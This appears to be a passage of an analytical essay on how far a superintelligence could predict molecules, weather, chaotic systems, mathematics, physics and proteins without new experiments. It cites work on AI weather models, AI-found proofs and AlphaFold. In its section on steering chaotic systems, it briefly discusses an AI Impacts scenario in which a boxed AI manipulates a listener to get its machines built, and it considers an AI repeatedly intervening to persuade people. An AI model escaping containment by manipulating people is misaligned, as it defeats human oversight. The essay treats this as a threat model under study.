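A neural network can also represent the wavefunction itself. With this method, a lower calculated energy is closer to the true one, so a program adjusts the network until the energy is as low as possible. This requires no training data, but each new molecule needs a long calculation, so researchers have mostly used the method on small molecules.

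### The argument over molecular machines

In a later online argument about nanotechnology, a critic who runs a company trying to build nanoscale machines argued that a superintelligence couldn't design them without new experiments. Fast, approximate simulations of reactions for building diamond structures had given precise predictions that then failed in the laboratory. Such methods also miss ways that the surfaces of silicon and gold rearrange themselves. The critic argued that an AI relying on these methods wouldn't know which of the effects they leave out were important, and couldn't find out from published results because many of them are wrong.

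Density functional theory approximates exchange and correlation, so the critic was wrong to say that it ignores them and therefore misses the weak van der Waals attraction between neighbouring molecules. Many of the approximations handle this attraction badly, but chemists routinely add a correction for it, and Skala uses one too.

Another participant imagined 10,000 of the best engineers thinking for a billion years, with 10^30 computer operations but no useful experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40% chance of success. The critic gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. That comparison is unfair because the energy of a given arrangement of atoms follows from an equation the engineers already have, while the number of fingers can't be worked out by thinking.

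The engineers might not have enough computing power for the calculation, though. A machine part made of 6,000 carbon atoms has 36,000 electrons. If we ignore constant factors, which are large in practice, the 10^30 operations available would allow an exact solution for about 100 electrons. Standard coupled cluster for the whole part would need about 80 times that many operations, while density functional theory would need a tiny fraction of them. The engineers would have to combine accurate calculations on small pieces with less demanding ones on the whole part.

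Drexler points out that designers can choose what to build, so they can choose structures that are easier to model. Stiff structures of carbon and hydrogen are among the easier ones, and designers can avoid parts whose behaviour depends on a small difference in energy. But engineers would also have to build the first working machine starting from existing equipment. Every reaction in that process would break or form bonds, which is harder to model than a finished part, and might start from a surface whose defects and impurities nobody has recorded. Better methods could make the reactions predictable, but engineers would still have to examine the surface.

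## Predicting the weather and other chaotic systems

Molecules are hard to predict because the calculations take too long, but the weather would be hard to predict even with unlimited computing power. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow exponentially, which scientists call chaos.

An error that starts at size δ has grown to δe^(λt) after a time t. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

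t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Errors double in a time of 0.69/λ. Because λ is a property of the system, a cleverer forecaster can't change it, but can reduce δ by measuring more accurately. Since δ is inside a logarithm, each tenfold reduction in δ extends the horizon by the same amount, 2.3/λ.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

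Jeffrey Heninger worked through an example for AI Impacts. A ball bounces without friction between three round posts, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. The player tries to keep the ball between the posts for as long as possible. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d.

1. Because the post is curved, the ball hits a part of the surface that is tilted differently, by an angle of at least d/R.
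2. The ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is off by twice as much, at least 2d/R.
3. By the time it has travelled the distance L to the next post, its path is off by at least 2Ld/R, which is 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) has become at least 2.4 cm. This is more than a post's radius, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a post may miss it. In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, so measuring ten times more accurately extends the prediction by only about 1.4 bounces.

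A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. A superintelligence that could place it with atomic precision, a million times more precisely, could predict only four times as many.

AI Impacts argues that 12 bounces is an absolute limit because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This is too strict. The principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, but it limits heavy objects much less. It would allow about 22 bounces for an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second. But the ten extra bounces would require placing the ball with an error over ten million times smaller than an atom, and vibrations in the posts would probably spoil the shot much sooner.

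### Brains and averages

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some predictions have provable limits, and that these may include predictions of what a person will do. Experimenters have found that single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the Lyapunov time of this chaos, 1/λ, at less than a second. It concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the best physically possible copy would stop matching the original within a second. But the Lyapunov time is the time an error takes to grow 2.7-fold. By the horizon formula, a copy accurate to one part in a billion would keep matching the original for about 21 Lyapunov times.

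It is less clear that chaos in neurons makes behaviour unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether its smallest disturbances ever grow large enough to affect what a person does. People often predict each other's behaviour correctly without knowing anything about neurons. An AI trying to persuade someone might likewise need only a good idea of how similar people usually respond.

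Heninger and Johnson also concede that the statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable when its exact behaviour isn't. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but the month will almost certainly be warmer than January. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. But statistical predictions can also fail if the statistics change unpredictably over time, or if the system can settle into several kinds of long-term behaviour depending on how it started.

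### Where the two-week limit comes from

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1963 that a very simple model of moving air could be chaotic. According to *Lorenz’s View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere*, that model did not provide a precise limit on how far ahead real weather can be predicted. The usual limit of two weeks comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who estimated it from a computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

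*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* compares this figure to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate. Both are reasonable extrapolations rather than laws of physics. In 1969, Lorenz estimated that the limit was "perhaps three weeks", and warned that he couldn't rigorously defend his assumptions.

Lorenz also gave a reason to expect a firm limit, even though the horizon formula allows any horizon if δ is small enough. Small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so smaller errors may also grow faster. Suppose an error takes three days to spread from one size of weather system to systems twice as large, and each earlier step, between smaller sizes, took two-thirds as long as the one after it. The total time is then 3 + 2 + 1⅓ + … days, which never exceeds nine, however small the original error. Meteorologists call this the real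 butterfly effect. Whether it applies to the atmosphere depends on how much of the wind's energy is in small swirls.

In 2019, *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, estimated how far ahead such weather can be predicted, using some of the most detailed physics-based models available. They ran forecasts from starting conditions that differed by only a tenth of the current uncertainty in those conditions. By day 15, the forecasts for one winter period differed about as much as weather maps picked at random from that time of year. One of them predicted slightly warmer weather than normal in northern Europe, which actually had a severe cold spell.

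Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit for forecasting large weather systems outside the tropics at about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. They calculated that making the starting conditions ten times more accurate would extend these forecasts by up to five days, but would extend forecasts of small events such as thunderstorms by much less. If they are right, a superintelligence could gain at most about five days, and would have to reduce the errors in the starting conditions to do so. It could do part of this by making better use of existing observations, but would probably also need new instruments.

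### What AI has added to forecasts

Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations for moving air in many short time steps. Most AI weather models instead learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to predict the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead. They then use each prediction as the starting point for the next. These models have forecast the weather up to ten days ahead more accurately than the best conventional programs, and some run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

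In August 2026, Google DeepMind and Google Research published a paper in *Nature* on an AI model that forecasts hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and extent of winds are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That gain amounts to about a decade of normal progress. The developers trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms.

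This model predicts a storm's strength well even though it divides the world into squares 28 km wide, and a version with 111 km squares also does well. Forecasters had assumed that a model needed very fine detail to do this, because a storm's strength depends on processes close to its centre. Google DeepMind says that nobody fully understands why such large squares are enough.

The model has also done well in live use. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported that by early September the model's five-day forecasts of storms' positions had errors up to 30% smaller than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reported that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models favoured Louisiana.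 However, Lowry found that the model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and that a method for combining and correcting several models did best. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes Google's next model, reports small but consistent improvements in forecasts of both path and strength.

These gains came at lead times of a few days, well within the two-week limit, so chaos can't have been the only thing holding earlier forecasts back. The gains also go against the reliability heuristic, which implies that an AI would have more to add at three weeks than at three days, because forecasts are far less reliable at three weeks. If the usual estimates are right, almost nobody can forecast well three weeks ahead, and the room for improvement is at shorter lead times.

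### Using AI models to test the limit

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit itself. They used GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model, to look for starting conditions that would have given better forecasts for 2020:

1. They ran a forecast from the standard estimate of the weather on a given day.
2. They compared it with what the weather then did.
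3. They worked backwards through the network to find which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, and made them.
4. They repeated this many times, gradually including later days.

The adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error at ten days, and all 732 improved. A smaller set, adjusted using 32 days of later weather, kept some skill for 33 days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least that long, and that small errors may affect it only weakly.

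Vonich and Hakim found these starting conditions with hindsight, however, and it is unclear how anyone could find them in advance. Because GraphCast is itself chaotic, tiny changes to its starting conditions have large effects later, so someone who knows the outcome can steer the forecast towards it. The changes had to be so fine that ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, was of little use beyond 14 days. For longer forecasts they switched to more precise arithmetic, which keeps more digits than any weather station measures.

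Some of the changes also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of the gap arises because the two models take different inputs. Pangu-Weather's improvement suggests that some of the changes corrected real errors in the initial conditions, and a superintelligence might learn to make those corrections without hindsight. That would improve forecasts a few days ahead, but it is weak evidence for a 30-day horizon.

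AI models may also understate how fast small errors grow. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran 50 forecasts with each of four AI models from a single date in June 2021. In all four, the differences between forecasts gradually spread to larger weather systems, as they should. But the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small differences well. The clearest case was NeuralGCM, which combines AI with conventional physics. For features about 400 km across, its forecasts began less than a tenth as far apart as those of a conventional model, and the differences did not grow quickly enough to close that gap early on. In the other three models, differences at that scale began at about their full size, which left no room for rapid growth.

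Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think AI models miss the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast processes. A model trained on such data learns the average effect of these processes on large weather systems, but not how quickly they magnify errors. The researchers tested this in a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the full data, but the networks trained on the full data did reproduce something like the butterfly effect.

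They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead per step. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version showed rapid growth of small errors, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that decline may simply be because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each one.

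The researchers also trained networks to work out past weather from later conditions. This should be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about the past, yet one network made useful estimates 6.5 days back. A model can therefore predict large weather systems well without behaving like the real atmosphere in other respects. If AI models leave out a process that limits predictability, being able to predict far ahead within such a model is weak evidence that the same is possible in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that the conventional models may be wrong too. The best test would be whether an AI's forecasts, made in advance, repeatedly prove useful beyond two weeks.

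### Steering instead of predicting

Critics of the argument from chaos reply that people can't predict chaotic systems far ahead either, yet they make plans and carry them out. They say a superintelligence could do the same by avoiding chaotic systems, adjusting its plans repeatedly or changing a system so that it is no longer chaotic.

Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back, so it rarely bounces chaotically among the posts. People also build houses that can withstand any likely storm, which makes it less important to know when one will come. Engineers can even remove chaos from some systems. A double pendulum, a rod hanging from the end of another rod, swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot up and down fast enough can hold it upright.

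Repeated correction works only if the controller measures and pushes again before the error grows from δ to A, the largest error that the available push can undo. By the horizon formula, the time between corrections must be less than (1/λ) ln(A/δ). If A is smaller than δ, no schedule is fast enough, because the controller can't reliably tell which way to push.

Errors in large weather systems take a day or more to double, which leaves plenty of time between corrections. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjust their actions daily. It is harder to supply enough energy. Warming a block of air 1,000 km square and 1 km deep by a tenth of a degree takes about 10¹⁷ joules, the output of some 1,400 large power stations for a day, and even that change is probably smaller than the uncertainty in the air's measured temperature. More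 accurate measurements would make smaller changes useful, and a controller might release energy already stored in the air, so a superintelligence could perhaps do much better than people. It would still need sensors and equipment over a vast area.

Steering a chaotic system also requires continued contact with it. AI Impacts describes a story in which a boxed AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that ends with the AI's machines being built. Chaos makes this plan hopeless if the AI can act only once. An AI that could watch what happened and speak again would need to predict only as far as its next chance to intervene, unless someone else was steering the system the other way.

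These replies show that chaos need not prevent an AI from getting what it wants, but an uncontrolled system such as a hurricane remains just as hard to forecast.

### Processes with no shortcut

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues for a different limit, which he calls computational irreducibility. A formula can give a planet's position a thousand years from now without calculating its position on every day in between. Wolfram thinks many processes have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn the outcome is to carry out every step.

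Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its neighbours'. Some very simple rules produce patterns that look random. He treats everything that happens in nature as a computation, and proposes that most complicated processes are equally sophisticated computations. On this view, an AI generally can't find the result of such a process without working through its steps.

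Chaos makes prediction hard because small measurement errors grow, while irreducibility makes it hard because there is no shortcut to computing every step. A system can have either one without the other. One chaotic process with a shortcut is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop any whole part, and repeat. The result after n steps is just the fractional part of 2ⁿ times the original number. But any error in the original number doubles at each step, so somebody who knows only its first 30 binary digits knows nothing about the result after 30 steps. A cellular automaton can be irreducible, but every cell is exactly black or white, so its starting state can be known without error, and running all the steps gives a perfect prediction.

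Irreducibility therefore doesn't prevent prediction if a computer can carry out the steps faster than nature does. It matters more when the steps require too much computation, as they can for electrons in molecules.

Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. The network continued simple patterns correctly but got complicated ones only roughly right. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the network was tiny by current standards and one network's failure doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. Computer scientists have proved that some computations can't be shortened much, but we can't infer from this which natural processes have the same limit.

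Wolfram also says that every irreducible process contains "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that take much less work to predict, and that AI may help find them. AI weather models seem to have found a large one. A conventional program takes many short steps to forecast one day, while the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather takes one. Meteorologists solved the equations step by step for decades before anyone knew that such a good shortcut existed, so other fields where people still simulate every step may have shortcuts too.

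## Mathematics and fundamental physics

Mathematicians can look for shortcuts without taking any measurements. The mathematician Vladimir Arnold called mathematics "the part of physics where experiments are cheap". Yang-Hui He's *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics* illustrates this remark with Carl Friedrich Gauss. At 16, Gauss studied tables of prime numbers, extended them by hand and guessed that there are about x/ln x primes below x. Mathematicians proved him right in 1896.

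Mathematics shows how far intelligence can get when it rarely has to wait for data, although theorems aren't natural laws, because they would be true in any universe. Physicists who study the most basic particles and forces reason in much the same way, but their experiments are among the slowest and most expensive in science. Comparing the two fields gives some idea of how much data matter once reasoning is plentiful.

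### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points evenly spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs. A large square grid can give more. Because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², most points in the grid have 16 others exactly √65 away (one across and eight up, seven across and four down, and so on). If that distance is the unit, n points give nearly 8n pairs.

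Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs per point, but they need larger grids, so the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified proof, which works roughly as follows:

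1. Write each grid point as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Moving from one point to another then means adding a complex number.
2. Replace these numbers with a richer number system in which every number has f complex coordinates. Erdős's grid is the case f = 1.
3. Find many numbers in the system that have size exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them moves any point by exactly one unit in each coordinate.
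4. Take all the points inside a suitable region and plot only one coordinate of each. This gives a set of points in an ordinary plane, many of them one unit apart.
5. Repeat with larger and larger f.

The number of points, n, is at most A^f, and twice the number of pairs is at least B^f, where A and B are constants and B > A. The number of pairs therefore grows at least as fast as n raised to the power log B / log A, which is more than 1. In the simplified proof this power is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed power greater than 1.

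In most sequences of number systems, the points get sparser as f grows, so more pairs would be lost than the extra moves add. Algebraists had known since the 1960s how to build sequences that avoid this, and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. The AI's main new step was to let f grow without limit in Erdős's problem.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, explains why people had missed the disproof. A mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know an advanced part of algebra well enough to see that it already contained the answer. Each of these was unlikely, and the AI did all four. Its advantage was wide reading and patience, and it didn't need a concept that people lacked.

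Timothy Gowers, another contributor, measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert finish it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction and to try number systems of increasing size. He guessed that the full series would be fairly short. He was relieved that the AI had disproved the conjecture, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. But he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

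### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A result on matrix multiplication from that autumn is much harder to explain away. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on a large matrix cut into four blocks, then on each block cut into four, and so on. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, which gives about n^2.81 operations. By 2024 people had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

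*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how AI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication in two steps. In October OpenAI published an AI proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Human researchers soon found their own proofs and extended the result to other number systems. By the end of the month one of them, Shpilka, had written up an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

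In November the AI proved that no method can do better. The proof supposes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly compress networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for such networks, and the repeated compression would make them smaller than that, so the faster method can't exist. OpenAI put the result into Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

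Gowers had found it easy to imagine a computer finding a counterexample after trying many things. It is harder to imagine a computer finding, by luck, a proof that covers every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the work must be at least a few times n², which leaves open whether the exponent is greater than 2.

The result also proves that no one, including a superintelligence, can lower the exponent below 9/4, or 2.25. People had reached 2.371 and many thought 2 was possible, so the room for improvement was about a third of what they had supposed. For matrices with a million rows, the better exponent means about five times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors, but Maier doesn't expect any change in practical computing.

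### How many problems, and which kinds

On 6 October OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), was stunned to find one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less alike. The trick replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, and Sauer had already used it in unexpected places himself.

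djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 had a solution. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. AI is therefore not mainly a machine for finding counterexamples, as one might have guessed from the unit distance problem.

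One of the solved problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. It concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. In one version, each whole number scores +1 if it is the product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is the product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if any prime divides it more than once. The hypothesis says that the total score of the numbers up to x grows hardly faster than √x, which is about how far the number of heads minus tails drifts in x coin tosses.

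Mentions in papers measure how famous a problem is, and a count can't show how hard the other 68 are. OpenAI's model also produced nothing publishable for about 90% of the problems it tried. Even so, mathematicians had computers, search engines and each other, and their best total for a year was four. They must have been far below the limit of what is possible in mathematics, and the systems that overtook them are not superintelligences.

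It probably helped that an AI can attempt a proof, learn from a program whether it is valid, and try again millions of times, without anyone having to grow cells or build a detector. OpenAI had to withdraw three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a wrong sign, and it had not checked any of them in Lean, a proof-checking program.

### Answers and understanding

In September 2026, before most of these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. 刘 (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, explains that the medallists see the solution of a famous problem as a sign of understanding, because it has usually required a new idea, which other mathematicians then simplify until students can learn it. A company that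 produces solutions as fast as it can may not gain that understanding.

Three days earlier, Tao (2026) had compared good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of π, but the answer would probably teach nobody anything. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. Some proofs by people already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully understand.

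The unit distance proof is evidence for both sides. People understood it quickly, and Will Sawin found a simpler version that uses one prime number where the AI had used many. Bloom thinks it showed that number theory is much more useful for such problems than mathematicians suspected. But it gave them no new geometric tools, which he thinks a proof of the conjecture would probably have provided.

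The objection is about what people learn from an answer, so it matters less for judging how well an AI could model nature than it does to mathematicians. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for the October results. He has no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas in them, but adds that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

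### Many theories and too few collisions

Physicists completed the Standard Model in the 1970s. It describes every known particle and every force except gravity, but doesn't explain dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together, or why particles have the masses they do. Theorists have proposed many extensions. As Amodei noted, there is too little accelerator data to choose between them, so a cleverer theorist would mostly propose more.

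Something like this happened in December 2015, when two teams at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy of 750 GeV. (One GeV is a little more than the energy in a proton's mass.) The excess might have been a sign of a new particle, and theorists wrote about 500 papers to explain it. By August 2016 the LHC had collected more data and the excess had disappeared. An AI could have written 5,000 papers in those eight months, but they would also have been about a particle that didn't exist.

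The most ambitious theories combine gravity with quantum mechanics. Their effects should become strong near the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, which is nearly 10¹⁵ times the energy at which the LHC collides protons (about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV). An accelerator with the LHC's magnets would need a ring about 2,500 light-years around to reach the Planck energy. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, hopes to build a 91-kilometre ring that would reach six or seven times the LHC's energy, probably in the 2070s.

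Quantum gravity should also affect collisions at lower energies, but very weakly. If the effect shrinks with the square of the energy, as it does in many theories, it changes an LHC collision by about one part in 10³⁰. The physics blog 4gravitons says that people looking for the ultimate laws can predict "almost nothing" at the scales anyone can measure. An AI would therefore have almost no evidence for choosing between such laws, like the AI that watched the falling apple.

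### Getting more from the same machines

Physicists can still do a lot without a larger accelerator, and an AI could help with most of it. They have yet to work out many consequences of their existing theories. In quantum field theory, the mathematics behind the Standard Model, they calculate what particles do by adding up diagrams, and each extra loop makes the calculation far harder. By September 2026 Anthropic's models had completed a calculation with nine loops. An essay on Planet Musings says that this surprised the experts, but that it was in a sense a mathematics problem and gave no fundamental new insight into physics. The essay also says that OpenAI settled a key question about the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids flow. The rumours that followed, that OpenAI had solved the equation itself and so explained turbulence, were false.

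In another case, from February 2026, an AI found a formula for a kind of collision between gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. Physicists had often assumed that this kind of collision couldn't happen. Alfredo Guevara and his colleagues had worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand, but the results were extremely long. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified them and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, which another version of the model proved in about 12 hours. The formula applies to a mathematical version of spacetime with two dimensions of time, so no accelerator can test it directly.

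AI can also help physicists get more information from particle collisions. According to a news summary on Slashdot, Mark Thomson, then about to become head of CERN, said machine learning had brought "very, very, very big improvements" at the LHC. He was referring to the study of extremely rare events that bear on how particles acquired mass after the big bang. An analysis that picks out twice as many of the wanted events, with no more false alarms, is as useful as running the accelerator four times as long. However, protons cross inside an LHC detector tens of millions of times a second, and data from only a few thousand of those crossings are kept. A superintelligence could choose better which ones to keep, but it couldn't recover data already discarded, or find in old data a collision at an energy the LHC never reached.

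Some cheaper experiments test much higher energies indirectly. Theories that unite the forces other than gravity at around 10¹⁶ GeV predict that protons very rarely decay. Physicists in Japan have watched 50,000 tonnes of water since 1996 without seeing such a decay, which has ruled out some of these theories. But the expected lifetime of a proton grows as the fourth power of the energy at which the forces unite, so testing an energy twice as high takes 16 times as much water or time. Other physicists have used room-sized equipment to check whether the electron's charge is slightly lopsided. They have found no sign that it is, which rules out many possible particles too heavy for the LHC to make. An AI might well think of more experiments like these.

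In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 AI-generated designs for instruments that detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. Their program started with a large array of possible lasers and mirrors and adjusted all the settings together to reduce noise. The best designs could search up to 50 times as much space as the best realistic human design, because they could detect events nearly four times as far away. The researchers had to work out afterwards why some of the stranger designs succeeded. People already have this software, and a superintelligence with better designs would still have to get the detector built.

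### Could thought alone find the next theory?

The 2013 commenter doubted that an AI would have much of an edge in physics. This now looks wrong for calculation and for working out what a theory implies, because those tasks are close to mathematics, where mathematicians with computers have fallen well behind AI. The reliability heuristic also fails here. Nothing people produce is more reliable than a checked proof, but having reliable proofs for solved problems is little evidence of how well people can handle unsolved ones.

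The commenter's doubt is more plausible for discovery, meaning establishing that a theory describes the actual world. In particle physics, people and AI would have to wait for the same accelerator. But the obstacle there is a shortage of data, while the commenter's reason was that a better mind would have little left to do.

An AI might get around part of the shortage by explaining numbers that physicists have already measured. The Standard Model has about 19 numbers that it doesn't explain, including the particles' masses. 4gravitons suggests that the ultimate laws should explain at least some of these masses through a simpler theory. Physicists could test such a theory against data they already have.

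A formula that matched only one of the numbers would not be enough evidence for a theory. Experimenters have measured the mass of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, as about 206.768 times the electron's, with an error of roughly one part in 45 million. If a program tried 45 million arbitrary formulas, we would expect about one to fit by luck, and an AI could try far more than that in an afternoon. If a short theory gave all 19 numbers from two or three inputs, luck would be a very poor explanation, and physicists would have strong evidence for the theory without waiting for the 2070s. Nobody knows whether such a theory exists. Some physicists suspect that many of the numbers are accidents of how our part of the universe formed, in which case no formula for them exists.

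## Protein structure and cell biology

AI can predict the shapes of many proteins to within the width of an atom. It is much worse at predicting how a living cell will respond when a biologist alters one of its genes. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, but success in predicting their shapes mostly hasn't carried over to predicting how cells respond, mainly because the data on cell responses isn't as good.

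### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. The protein folding problem is to work out the shape from the order of the amino acids. Biologists can measure a shape in the laboratory, but a single protein could take years.

A typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ different shapes, as Hassabis explained in his Nobel lecture, so no computer could try them all. Yet proteins fold in milliseconds, because the forces between their atoms push them towards shapes with less energy. A computer can in principle simulate this motion, but the atoms move so fast that it must recalculate their positions about a trillion times to cover one millisecond. Researchers worked on physical models of proteins for decades.

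AlphaFold learned from examples how a protein's final shape depends on its sequence, so it doesn't simulate the folding. The examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which biologists had been adding measured structures since 1971. It held about 170,000 when DeepMind was developing the program. AlphaFold also used public collections of genetic sequences, which contain indirect evidence about shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match, so pairs that change together across many species are probably close together. DeepMind designed the network to use this evolutionary evidence and some physical constraints, and to refine each prediction several times.

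Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict protein structures, using structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. The best scores barely improved for about a decade before AlphaFold first entered in 2018. Experimenters needed predictions accurate to about the width of an atom, and AlphaFold 2 reached that standard in 2020. The organisers declared the problem solved, and DeepMind went on to predict the shapes of over 200 million proteins.

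People had been stuck trying to compute a protein's shape from known physics. AlphaFold avoided that computation by inferring a new regularity from data, which links a protein's sequence to its final shape without describing how it folds.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules, and researchers use it to look for new drugs. A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes what such programs still can't do. AlphaFold predicts only the parts of a protein that hold a fairly fixed shape and resemble proteins in its training data. Many proteins also have floppy parts, which can affect how they interact with other molecules, and AlphaFold provides no information about those interactions. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all kinds of living things, can write new stretches of DNA and identify mutations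 that may cause disease. But it is unlikely to find the cause of an illness that results from mutations in several genes at once.

Biologists can't tell what a protein will do in a cell from its shape alone, even if they have the shape right. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that someone still has to make the protein and test it in a living system. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, that biologists can't reliably say whether bacteria will make a working protein from a plant gene until they try it.

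### How cells respond to an altered gene

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell will respond to an intervention, such as giving it a drug or switching off a gene. Much of the training data comes from Perturb-seq, in which biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter different genes in a large pool of cells, then measure the RNA in each cell. Cells copy genes into RNA before using them, so the amount of RNA from each gene shows how active that gene is. The model has to predict these amounts for alterations that weren't in its training data.

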